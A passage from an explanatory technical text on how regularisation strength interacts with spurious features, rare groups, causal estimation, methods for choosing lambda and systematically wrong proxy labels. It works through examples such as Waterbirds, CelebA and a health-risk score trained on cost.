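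They also found that earlier studies had overestimated the harm. Because many ImageNet pictures fit more than one class, they rescored the networks, counting any plausible label as correct. Accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes then fell by 1% on average instead of 5%. Strong cropping had reduced accuracy on barn spiders from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but it gave the best result of any setting under the better labels. Much of the loss was therefore disagreement with the original labels rather than error on the intended target. Even so, 37 classes lost more than 4%, compared with 83 under the original labels.

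### Rare groups and the worst-group objective

A class can also contain a group so small that its errors barely change the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which they trained networks to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA show blond men, so "man" is a good but unintended clue that the hair is dark. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

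They compared the usual objective, which minimises the average loss over all examples, with one that minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. The second method, called group distributionally robust optimisation, requires the designer to define the groups in advance and label every training example with its group. They trained with each objective at the standard penalty weight of 0.0001 and at a larger one, 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Accuracy on new pictures was as follows.

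| Data | Objective | Penalty | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Average loss | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Average loss | Strong | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Worst-group loss | Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Worst-group loss | Strong | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | Average loss | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Average loss | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% |
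| Waterbirds | Worst-group loss | Standard | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group loss | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% |

On CelebA, the strong penalty with the usual objective raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group. With the worst-group objective, the same penalty more than doubled the worst group's accuracy and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points.

The training accuracies explain the difference. At the standard penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so both objectives were close to zero and the choice between them made little difference. A strong penalty makes a perfect fit impossible, so the objective determines which examples the network gets wrong. In CelebA, training accuracy on the worst group fell from 99.9% to 40.4% under the average loss, but was still 93.4% under the worst-group objective. Most of that accuracy carried over to new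 pictures, because the penalty had also narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

In Waterbirds, the gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest group but only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On MultiNLI, a stronger squared-weight penalty gave similar or worse results, but early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of the model trained with the worst-group objective from 66.4% to 77.7%.

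### When too little penalty is worse

A large model with no penalty can fit the rare cases without learning anything useful from them. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the examples so each group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Networks wide enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, although their average error was lower.

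Their explanation, which they prove for a linear model, again depends on the length of the weight vector. Without a penalty, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that separates the classes by a fixed margin. A model can memorise an example by putting weight on its chance details, but this adds length. If the model uses the unintended feature, it has to memorise the exceptions, so the squared length grows with their number. If it uses the intended feature, it has to memorise every example for which that feature is too noisy, so the squared length grows with the size of the whole training set. The unintended feature therefore gives the shorter solution when exceptions are rare and the intended feature is noisy. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss does not change the direction that gradient descent approaches.

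Simulations with 3,000 examples were consistent with the explanation. When 90% of examples followed the unintended correlation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5% and the largest models about 55%. When half followed it, the large models did better than all the small ones. Cutting the larger groups in CelebA to the size of the smallest left 3.4% of the training set, but a wide network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

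Whether a penalty helps or harms depends on how much weight each solution requires and how much that weight reduces the loss. An unintended feature with a large scale and few exceptions requires little weight, so the model keeps using it despite the penalty. Memorising the exceptions requires a lot of weight, so a strong penalty prevents it. If the loss is a plain average, the model then gets the exceptions wrong. If the loss gives them enough importance, the model has to learn a feature that also works for them, provided the data contain one.

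A penalty can also remove an unintended feature that contributes little to the fit. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), 18 of 30 one-layer language-model-style networks trained without weight decay ended up using a rule based on the first symbol of a sequence. The rule worked on data similar to the training data but was right only about 55% of the time on a different kind of test. None of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up using it.

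*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compared methods that mark parts of the input for a model to ignore, an approach related to penalties meant to remove unintended features. In four of the methods, worst-group accuracy depended on weight decay and hardly at all on how many examples were marked. Another method worked just as well without weight decay.

Other evidence suggests that a penalty of ordinary strength matters less. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA was about 5% lower without weight decay than at the best setting. After the researchers retrained only the last layer, networks without weight decay performed almost as well as the best. The penalty had mainly changed how the last layer used the features, not which features the network had learned. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness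 Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a tuned squared-weight penalty changed measures of fairness between groups by less than 0.5% in most cases, while a penalty on absolute weights sometimes widened the gaps. These small effects are consistent with the large ones in the table, where the strong penalty was at least a thousand times the standard one.

### Regularisation bias in causal estimates

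Sometimes the designer wants a single number from the model, such as the effect of a medical treatment, and a penalty that improves the predictions can distort it. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, analyse this problem with two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here Y is the outcome, D is the treatment, and X is the other measurements that affect both. We want to estimate θ, the effect of the treatment. The functions g and m are unknown. U and V are noise, where U averages to zero for any values of X and D, and V averages to zero for any value of X.

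Suppose D is the dose of a drug, X the severity of the illness and Y the length of the hospital stay, all measured relative to their averages. Sicker patients receive higher doses and stay longer, but the drug has no effect, so θ is zero. Let g(X) = X and m(X) = X, and let X and V each have a variance of 1. A penalised method learns g from past patients and shrinks it by 20%, to 0.8X. Subtracting this from Y leaves 0.2X of the effect of severity in the outcome. Regressing the remainder on the dose gives an estimated drug effect of 0.2/2 = 0.1. The drug appears to lengthen the stay only because the penalty shrank the estimated effect of severity.

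More data reduce this bias more slowly than they reduce the random error in the estimate of θ. The random error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, but penalised estimates of a complicated g typically improve more slowly because of the bias that the penalty adds. As n grows, the bias in the estimate of θ becomes large relative to the random error, and a confidence interval that ignores the bias narrows around the wrong value.

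The correction has five steps.

1. Divide the patients at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, learn an estimate ĝ of the effect of the other measurements on the outcome, and an estimate m̂ of the dose that those measurements predict.
3. For each patient in the second half, compute the part of the dose that the measurements do not predict, V̂ = D − m̂(X), and the remaining outcome, Y − ĝ(X).
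4. Estimate the effect as θ̂ = Σ V̂(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ V̂D.
5. Exchange the two halves, repeat the calculation and average the two estimates.

In the drug example, suppose the penalty also shrinks m by 20%. The numerator in step 4 then averages 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the denominator 1.2, so the estimated effect is 0.03 instead of 0.1. If both functions were off by 10%, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.05 and the corrected one 0.009. The corrected estimate's bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it falls much faster than the uncorrected estimate's bias as the errors shrink.

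The product arises because step 4 chooses θ to make the average of (Y − θD − g(X))(D − m(X)) equal to zero. At the true values this expression is UV. A small error δ(X) in g changes it by an amount proportional to δ(X)V, and a small error δ(X) in m changes it by an amount proportional to δ(X)U. Both changes average to zero because U and V each average to zero at every value of X. The average therefore shifts only when g and m both contain errors. Statisticians call an expression with this property a Neyman-orthogonal score.

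Dividing the patients also prevents a separate source of bias. If the same patients were used for both ĝ and the final estimate, the errors in ĝ could correlate with the noise in those patients' records, and δ(X)V would no longer average to zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a ĝ that includes a tiny fraction of each patient's outcome. Its error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, but without the division it leaves a bias that grows relative to the random error. Exchanging the halves in step 5, called cross-fitting, lets every patient contribute to the final estimate.

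The two functions still have to be learned reasonably well. If each function's error falls in proportion to n^(−0.3), having 100 times as many patients divides each error by about 4 and their product by about 16. The random error falls only by a factor of 10, so the bias becomes negligible by comparison. It would not if the errors fell more slowly than n^(−0.25). The method also assumes that X includes everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors choose the dose partly from a symptom that nobody recorded, orthogonal scores and sample splitting do not remove the resulting bias.

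## Why the strength of a penalty is hard to choose

The correction for causal estimates still needs two penalised models, and somebody has to choose λ for each. In the one-weight example the best λ was σ²/w², the noise variance divided by the squared true weight, and a designer normally knows neither number. Liang, Bach and colleagues, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regularization for Smooth Parametric Models*, derive a similar formula for any smooth loss and penalty. With a large number n of training examples, and in suitably simplified units, adding the penalty changes the expected loss on new cases by about

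(½λ²‖ṙ‖² − λ tr r̈) / n²

Here ṙ is the gradient of the penalty and tr r̈ its total curvature, both evaluated at the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. The first term is the error added by bias, and the second is the error removed by lowering variance. The best λ is therefore tr r̈/‖ṙ‖², which for ridge regression with d weights is d divided by the squared length of the weight vector. Calculating it requires the weights that training is meant to find. Liang and colleagues suggest substituting a preliminary unpenalised estimate, which in the simplest case leads to the James–Stein formula.

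### Choosing λ from the data

Cross-validation uses held-out labels in place of the unknown answer.

1. Divide the training examples at random into, say, five equal parts.
2. For each candidate λ, train on four parts and measure the loss on the fifth. Repeat this until every part has had its turn as the test.
3. Average the five losses and pick the λ with the lowest average.
4. Retrain on all the examples with that λ.

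Five-fold cross-validation does not need the noise level, but it does need examples that are independent of each other and resemble the cases the model will be used on. It chooses the λ with the lowest estimated error against the labels for a model trained on four fifths of the data. With 20 candidates, it takes 100 training runs before the final one. If the penalty is added to the average loss, the best λ in the one-weight model is proportional to 1/n, so a value tuned on four fifths of the examples is a quarter too large for the full set.

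Generalised cross-validation avoids the retraining. In linear regression, a single fit is enough to work out how badly the model would have predicted each example if training had omitted it. One divides the example's residual (its label minus the prediction) by 1 − h, where h is the amount by which the prediction moves when that example's own label rises by one. Generalised cross-validation replaces each h with the average over all examples:

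GCV(λ) = (1/n) Σ residual² / (1 − df/n)²

The effective number of weights, df = Σ d²/(d² + λ), equals the actual number when λ is zero and falls towards zero as λ grows. A small λ gives small residuals but also a small denominator, so a close fit does not automatically score well. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (Kindermann and Raik, 2018) cites a result of the statistician Grace Wahba. If the noise is independent and has equal variance, the score estimates the squared error of the predictions against noise-free labels, plus a constant that comes from the noise. The constant is the same for every λ, so it does not affect the choice of λ.

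For a single weight the minimum has a closed form. If ŵ is the least-squares weight, S the sum of the squared feature values and s² the usual estimate of the noise variance from the residuals, then

λ = s² / (ŵ² − s²/S)

This is σ²/w² with estimates in place of the true values. The subtraction corrects for noise, which makes ŵ² too large on average. If the denominator is zero or negative, the score keeps falling as λ rises, and the rule removes the feature.

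In the earlier example, S was 10, the noise variance 5 and the true weight 1. The best fixed λ was 5, and any fixed λ above 20 did worse than no penalty. If s² is exactly right, the rule gives a λ of 2.9 when ŵ = 1.5, 10 when ŵ = 1, and 36 when ŵ = 0.8. It drops the feature when ŵ is below about 0.71. If the noise is normal, the rule gives a λ above 20 in about 42% of training sets, including the roughly one third in which it drops the feature. The chosen λ varies less when many weights share it, because the errors in their individual estimates partly cancel.

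Marginal likelihood uses the reading of a penalty as a prior belief, in which λ = σ²/τ² and τ² is the prior variance of each weight. For a given noise variance, each λ implies a probability for the whole list of training labels, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. The rule picks the λ that makes the recorded labels most probable. For ridge regression the logarithm of this probability is, up to a constant,

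−½ YᵀC⁻¹Y − ½ log det C, with C = σ²I + τ²XXᵀ

A larger τ² improves the first term, because large weights can then account for large labels, but it worsens the second, because a wide prior spreads its probability over more possible lists of labels. The rule needs no held-out data and can estimate σ² in the same calculation, but it needs a complete probability model. In the one-weight example, it gives the same formula as generalised cross-validation, with σ² in place of s². The two can give different results when there are several weights. For example, if one weight is large and the rest are zero, no single normal distribution describes them well, and the λ that makes the labels most probable may not predict best.

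The discrepancy principle comes from the study of inverse problems, in which researchers work back from measurements to whatever produced them. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives the examples of sharpening a blurred photograph and inferring the initial temperatures along a metal rod from later ones. Many such problems are ill-posed, which here means that a tiny change in the measurements can change the solution enormously. Researchers in this field call ridge regression Tikhonov regularisation.

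If the measurements differ from the exact ones by a distance δ, even the true solution misses the measurements by δ. Clason (2021) therefore argues in *Regularization of Inverse Problems* that there is no reason to demand a closer fit. The rule is to start with a large λ, lower it in steps, and stop as soon as the length of the residual vector is at most τδ, where τ is now a constant slightly above 1. This rule requires knowing the noise level δ and does not minimise any error.

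The rule also tends to penalise too heavily. In the one-weight example with ten training examples, the expected squared length of the noise is 50. For a training set with ŵ = 1 and squared least-squares residuals that sum to 45, the rule stops at λ = 24 when τ is at its limit of 1, while generalised cross-validation chooses λ = 10. When τ = 1.05, every λ passes the test, so the rule removes the feature.

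### The Bakushinskii veto

In 1984 the mathematician A. B. Bakushinskii proved that, for ill-posed inverse problems, no rule that chooses the penalty's strength from the measurements alone can guarantee convergence in the worst case. Worst-case convergence means that, for every possible set of exact measurements, the largest error that any noise of size δ can cause shrinks to zero as δ does.

Let T be the operation that turns a solution into exact measurements, and let T⁺ be its inverse. Let R(y) be the solution that a method returns for measurements y when it chooses λ from y alone. Clason's version of the proof has three steps.

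1. Exact measurements y lie within δ of themselves for every δ, however small. R(y) does not depend on δ, so its error can shrink to zero only if it is zero already. Therefore R(y) = T⁺y for all exact measurements.
2. Take a sequence of exact measurements y₁, y₂, … that approaches y. Each yₙ is also a noisy version of y, and the noise shrinks to zero along the sequence. By the guarantee, R(yₙ) approaches T⁺y.
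3. By step 1, R(yₙ) is T⁺yₙ. So T⁺yₙ approaches T⁺y whenever yₙ approaches y, which means that T⁺ is continuous and the problem was not ill-posed.

A small example shows why a rule that chooses the penalty's strength from the measurements alone can fail. Suppose that T, which maps the solution to the measurements, divides the k-th component by k. Measurements with 1/k in position k and zeros elsewhere are exact if the solution has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The same measurements arise if the solution is zero and the noise has size 1/k. The method must return the same answer in both cases. In the first case, that answer must have a 1 in position k, but in the second it should approach zero as k grows, because the noise vanishes. A rule that also receives the noise level δ can treat the two cases differently.

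The theorem applies only to problems with infinitely many dimensions. If the list of components in the example stopped at 1,000, the inverse would magnify noise by at most 1,000, and the solution would converge as the noise vanished, even with λ = 0. Ridge regression with a fixed set of features is also finite, so the theorem does not rule out choosing its λ from the data. Clason notes that in finite dimensions such rules necessarily depend on the number of dimensions. Strongly correlated features still magnify noise, however, and convergence as noise vanishes is little guide to how a rule will perform on a training set with a lot of noise.

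The proof also relies on noise that could be mistaken for exact measurements. Many operations T smooth their input, so their exact measurements are smooth, while random noise is usually rough. Kindermann and Raik analyse the quasi-optimality rule, which picks the λ at which a small percentage change in λ alters the solution least. They prove that it converges if the noise is not too smooth relative to T.

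A rule for choosing the penalty strength, λ, can work well on most problems and still fail without warning. In *Heuristic parameter choice in Tikhonov method from minimizers of the quasi-optimality function*, Raus and Hämarik (2017) tested several rules on ten standard problems with known solutions, so they could compute the best λ. On nine of the problems, the average error under the quasi-optimality rule was between 1.01 and 1.57 times the smallest achievable. On the tenth, "heat", the error was more than 100 times the smallest in 66.7% of cases. The Hanke–Raus rule, a more cautious alternative, never failed this badly, but on most problems its error was about twice that of quasi-optimality. Raus and Hämarik add that it is difficult to tell whether the chosen λ is a good one without further information about the problem.

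With statistical noise, whether the Bakushinskiĭ veto holds depends on what one assumes about the noise. Becker (2018), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, proves that it holds if the noise may follow any distribution with zero mean and bounded variance. It fails if the noise is known to be Gaussian white noise, meaning independent normal errors of equal variance. Neighbouring readings of a smooth signal are almost equal, so most of the difference between them is noise, and half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance. Becker uses this estimate in a rule that requires the noise level and shows that the resulting method converges if the signal is smooth enough and the readings become denser as the noise shrinks. White noise causes a different problem for the discrepancy principle, because in infinite dimensions the residual can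 be infinitely long.

Similarly, some label errors are harder to detect than others. Random mistakes don't look like a pattern worth learning, but if people regularly report newsletters as spam, those wrong labels could be mistaken for the truth, like the noise in Bakushinskii's proof.

### Good predictions and the right variables

Even if the noise is known exactly, the best λ depends on what the model is for. *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) showed that the λ that gives the lasso's best predictions does not always select the right variables.

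Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, five with a true weight of 5 and 95 with a true weight of zero. Each least-squares weight equals the true weight plus normal noise with variance 1. The lasso soft-thresholds each least-squares weight by λ.

| λ | Total squared error of the weights | Irrelevant features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.3 |

Averaged over many training sets, predictions are best at a λ of about 1.4, but the model then keeps three irrelevant features for every relevant one. A λ of 3 removes nearly all the irrelevant features but more than doubles the error. This happens because the lasso shrinks every weight by the same λ. Removing most of the noise requires a λ well above the noise's typical size, and shrinking the five real weights by that amount adds about 5λ² to the squared error. Cross-validation chooses λ for prediction, so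 a scientist who wants to know which genes affect a disease should be wary of the list it produces.

### When the best ridge penalty is negative

There is one setting in which the best λ for ridge regression has a simple formula. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, credit it to Dobriban and Wager. The true weights are random and isotropic, which means that they favour no direction. If there are p of them, each has mean zero and variance α²/p. The signal-to-noise ratio is α²/σ². For a penalty relative to the average loss, the best λ is

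λ = (p/n) / (α²/σ²)

This agrees with the prior-belief formula. The noise variance divided by the variance of a weight is pσ²/α², and dividing by n converts it from the summed loss to the average loss. With 50 features and 100 examples, p/n is 0.5, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 gives a λ of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. Patil and colleagues prove that this λ remains the best even if the features are distributed differently when the model is used, as long as the relationship between features and labels stays the same. Generalised cross-validation on the training data can still find a good λ in that case. They caution that real weights are rarely isotropic.

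Without that assumption, the best λ can be negative. The ridge formula still works for moderately negative values, but the factor d²/(d² + λ) is then above 1 and enlarges the weights. This can help when the solution is already too small. If there are more features than examples, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is already partly shrunk, and a negative λ undoes some of that shrinkage but increases variance.

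Patil and colleagues work out when the best λ can be negative, for large numbers of features and examples. If the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training set, the best λ cannot be negative when there are fewer features than examples. It can be negative when there are more features than examples, the true weights lie mainly along directions in which the features vary a lot, and the noise is low.

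If only the distribution of the features changes between training and use, the best λ is never negative when there are fewer features than examples, but it can be when there are more. This happens, for example, when the training features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the features in use vary unusually strongly along the direction of the true weights. The more noise there is, the stronger that variation must be.

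A change in the true weights can make the best λ negative even when there are fewer features than examples. In the one-weight model, for example, suppose the training data still follow a weight of 1, with S = 10 and a noise variance of 5, but a different weight applies when the model is used.

| Weight in use | Best λ | Squared error at best λ | Squared error at λ = 5 | Squared error at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
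| 0.5 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

If the weight in use is 2, the estimate from the training data is too low, and increasing it by a third works better than leaving it unchanged. The best λ is negative when the weight in use exceeds 1.5.

Patil and colleagues observed a similar drift when they used ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits from MNIST images. They shifted the test distribution by removing more digits at each step. The best λ was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without fours, 0.00 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. Their table gives 1.44 when the ones are also removed, but a minus sign is probably missing, since λ becomes steadily more negative according to the caption.

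They found these values by comparing errors on the shifted test data, which a designer does not have at training time. They do not propose a way to tune λ under such a shift, which they say is not straightforward. They prove that with the best λ, more examples per feature never increase the expected error, whatever the shift. Adding data can make predictions worse when λ is badly chosen.

### Validation labels with the same fault

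All three rows of the table above use the same training data. Cross-validation would tend to select a λ near 5 in each, because the held-out examples also follow a weight of 1. The same numbers apply without any shift if the labels are wrong. Suppose the intended weight is 0.5 but the recorded labels double every effect. The best λ for the intended target is then 20, but cross-validation would still tend to select one near 5.

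A validation score, like the training objective, depends on the recorded labels and not on the intended target. Suppose two designers collect identical inputs and labels, but one wants the labels reproduced and the other thinks some of them are systematically wrong. Any rule that chooses the penalty strength λ from validation data alone must give both designers the same value, because their validation sets are identical. Collecting more validation data of the same kind only makes that value more precise.

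Cross-validation can even rule out a penalty that improves the model. If a strong penalty happened to stop a spam filter from learning to label newsletters as spam, the filter would match recipients' spam reports less closely, and cross-validation would favour a weaker penalty.

Random labelling errors do much less damage. If a fraction e of the validation labels is wrong, independently of the filter's own mistakes, a filter with true error q has an average measured error of e + (1 − 2e)q. With 6% of labels wrong, true errors of 0.5% and 1% become 6.44% and 6.88%. Both measured errors are too high, but for any e below one half the better filter still has the lower one on average. For the worse filter to score better, as in Cormack and Kołcz's example, the wrong labels must coincide with its mistakes more often than with the better filter's.

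Even a small separate validation set that records the intended answers would expose the fault. With 400 messages, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring values of λ, but a set of this size would easily reveal a filter that discards every newsletter.

### Weight decay in large models

Training a large language model costs too much to repeat for every fold and every candidate λ. Developers therefore test values on smaller models, and they need a rule for how λ should change with scale to apply the results to the large model.

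In language models, λ also works differently from the penalty in ridge regression. Developers commonly train them with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, and then adds an update based on the latest batch of text. The contribution of an early update therefore shrinks during training, to a fraction of about e^(−ηλN) after N steps at a constant learning rate.

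For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, about 5% of the first update remains after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% for a λ of 0.01. So λ here helps determine how much of the run the final weights reflect, and a value that works well for a long run may do very little in a short one.

The same expression shows how λ must change to keep that fraction constant. λ should be inversely proportional to the number of steps, which is the amount of training text divided by the batch size. It should therefore be halved if the text doubles at the same batch size, and doubled if the batch size doubles on the same text. Model size does not appear in the expression, but larger models often train with a lower learning rate η, which calls for a higher λ. Whether the fraction should stay constant as models grow has to be tested by experiment. *Power Lines* (2025) takes this empirical approach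 and fits scaling laws for weight decay and batch size in language model pre-training.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) shows how strongly weight decay and batch size can interact. It compared a constant batch size with one that grew during training, using a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. In the main experiments, with a weight decay of 0.1, the growing batch size gave better results. With a weight decay of 0.01, its advantage nearly vanished as training progressed, and the runs with a constant batch size did significantly worse than they had at 0.1. An engineer who tested the growing batch size only at 0.01 could have concluded that it was hardly worth using.

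Developers of language models usually judge a penalty strength, λ, by the loss on held-out text, where the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the training text contains a common misconception, the held-out text probably does too, so the λ with the lowest held-out loss produces the model that best predicts that text, including the misconception.

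## When the label is not the intended answer

Collecting more data does not make a proxy label more accurate. A model trained on the proxy gets better at predicting the proxy, and any systematic difference between the proxy and the intended answer remains. For the squared loss, this follows from a standard identity. If m(x) is the average label among all cases with input x, the expected loss of a model f on new cases is

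E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[(y − m(x))²]

The last term does not depend on f, so the best possible model is m. Now write each label as y = t(x) + b(x) + ε, where t(x) is the intended answer, b(x) is the average error in the labels of cases like x, and ε is random error that averages to zero for every x. Then

m(x) = t(x) + b(x)

More examples average out ε but leave b(x) in place, and so does tuning λ on validation labels with the same fault.

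If the model class cannot represent m, training can only approach the closest function in the class. Vituri and Feder (2026) analyse this case for the logarithmic loss in *Misspecified Universal Learning*. They compare a learner with the member of its class closest to the true source of the data. In the worst case, the best learner falls short of that member by about as much as it would if the source belonged to the class. The source is whatever produced the recorded labels, so the result describes how well a learner predicts those labels, whether or not they are right.

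### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 100 patients are equally ill, and the intended answer for each is 5 on some scale of medical need. The model's prediction for patient i is w + vᵢ. All patients share the weight w, while vᵢ belongs to details that only patient i has, such as an unusual combination of test results. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared vᵢ. At the minimum,

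prediction for patient i = ȳ + (yᵢ − ȳ)/(1 + λ)

where ȳ is the average label. With λ = 0, the model memorises every label. If the labels contain only random error with a standard deviation of 2, the typical error against the intended target (the root of the mean squared error) is also 2. It falls to 0.54 at λ = 3 and to 0.22 at λ = 19. No λ can bring it below 0.2, which is the typical error of ȳ itself, but more patients would.

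Early stopping has a similar effect, because all 100 examples change w in the same direction while only one example changes each vᵢ. If gradient descent starts from zero with no penalty and a step size of 0.01, the average prediction has reached ȳ after ten steps, but each prediction includes only about 10% of that patient's deviation from ȳ. After 500 steps it includes 99%, so the model has memorised the noise.

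Now suppose that every label is also 1 too low. The average label is then about 4, and so is the average prediction at every λ. The typical error at λ = 19 is 1.02, and even with unlimited patients and the best λ, it would only fall to 1. Early stopping doesn't help either, because training fits w to the shared error within the first few steps, before the model has memorised much noise.

Penalising w as well would pull the predictions towards zero, further from 5. If the labels were 1 too high, the same penalty would happen to help, but the designer cannot tell from the labels alone which case applies. A strong penalty can also remove a systematic error that affects only a few examples. It does so for the same reason that it overrode the correct label on the job offer, so the designer cannot count on it to remove only mistakes.

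Averaging can even make a systematic error worse. Meek notes that a classifier that consults several nearest neighbours may give a training example a different label from the one it has in the data. In the invented mail stream, 2% of the labels on ordinary mail are wrong. If these errors are independent, a vote among five similar messages is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. But recipients report 70% of the newsletters, which the designer counts as legitimate. A filter that copies one neighbour's label gets 70% of newsletters wrong, and a five-way vote gets 84% wrong.

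### A health-risk score trained on cost

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. It cites industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The intended target was a patient's need for care, but the score predicted the cost of that care.

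Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients with very high risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. According to Longterm Wiki, a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for the programme, while a score between the 55th and 96th percentiles left the decision partly to the patient's doctor. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

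The disparity arose because Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. If cost were proportional to the number of illnesses, a gap of 26.3% at equal cost would mean that spending per illness was about 21% lower for Black patients. Scientific American reports that the kind of spending also differed, with Black patients' costs coming more often from interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or hypertension.

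*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that models in this case predicted costs equally well for both groups. A developer who compared the groups' errors against the labels would therefore have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the fault because they also had records of the patients' illnesses.

They then tried several alternatives. They measured improvement by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, a US health-care research organisation. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining the algorithm on data about patients' health reduced the bias by 84%. The original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black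 patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that their results might not apply elsewhere. Their later guide for practitioners, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, nevertheless describes choosing the wrong target as a far more common fault than predicting the right one poorly. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the playbook's advice to concentrate on what the algorithm predicts, because an algorithm with a biased proxy as its target will be biased whatever inputs it uses.

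That last claim is too strong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to the same case, trains simple and complex models to predict future costs, and tests whether they identify patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a risk score more accurate and more equitable.

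Suppose, for example, that cost equals need plus access to care, and that need and access are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Inputs | Squared error against the labels (cost) | Squared error against the intended target (need) |
|---|---|---|
| Need and access | 0 | 1 |
| Need only | 1 | 0 |

Removing access to care as an input is equivalent to an infinite penalty on its weight alone. A penalty can therefore correct a systematic error if the designer knows which feature introduces it. Cross-validation against cost, however, would always favour keeping the feature. In real data, access to care also affects which illnesses doctors record, so removing one input is unlikely to remove all of its influence.

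### Steinhardt's argument about hidden variables

Anyone who looks at the health score's labels can see that they record costs. A mismatch is harder to notice when the model has an internal variable that its designer has already named "need". Steinhardt examines models with a hidden, or latent, variable z that links the input x to the output y:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y, z | x)

The designer fits the model to predict y and then reads off z. If the model is well specified, enough data will give the right distribution for z, subject to some technical conditions. If it is misspecified, it can predict y accurately and still give the wrong distribution for z, so a variable the designer calls a customer's preferences may not represent them.

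In his example, y is the drink a customer buys and z is how much the customer values each drink. Customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data omit the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to another variable that tracks temperature, or its estimates of what customers want may become less certain. It may also move the estimated values of the drinks closer together, so that chance accounts for more of the choices. Any of these changes can improve purchase predictions while distorting the estimated preferences.

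The same thing can happen with health costs. Suppose two patients each have a need of 5, but the health system spends $2,000 per unit of need on one and $1,600 on the other, so their costs are $10,000 and $8,000. A model that uses $2,000 per unit for everyone estimates their needs as 5 and 4. It reproduces both costs exactly but underestimates the second patient's need.

Sometimes a misspecified model has no true parameter value to find, as in Steinhardt's example of a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. Suppose y = x² without noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly over a range. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which equals twice the midpoint of the range.

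| Training range | Best line | Typical error on [0, 1] | Typical error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 2.17 | 1.16 | 0.07 |

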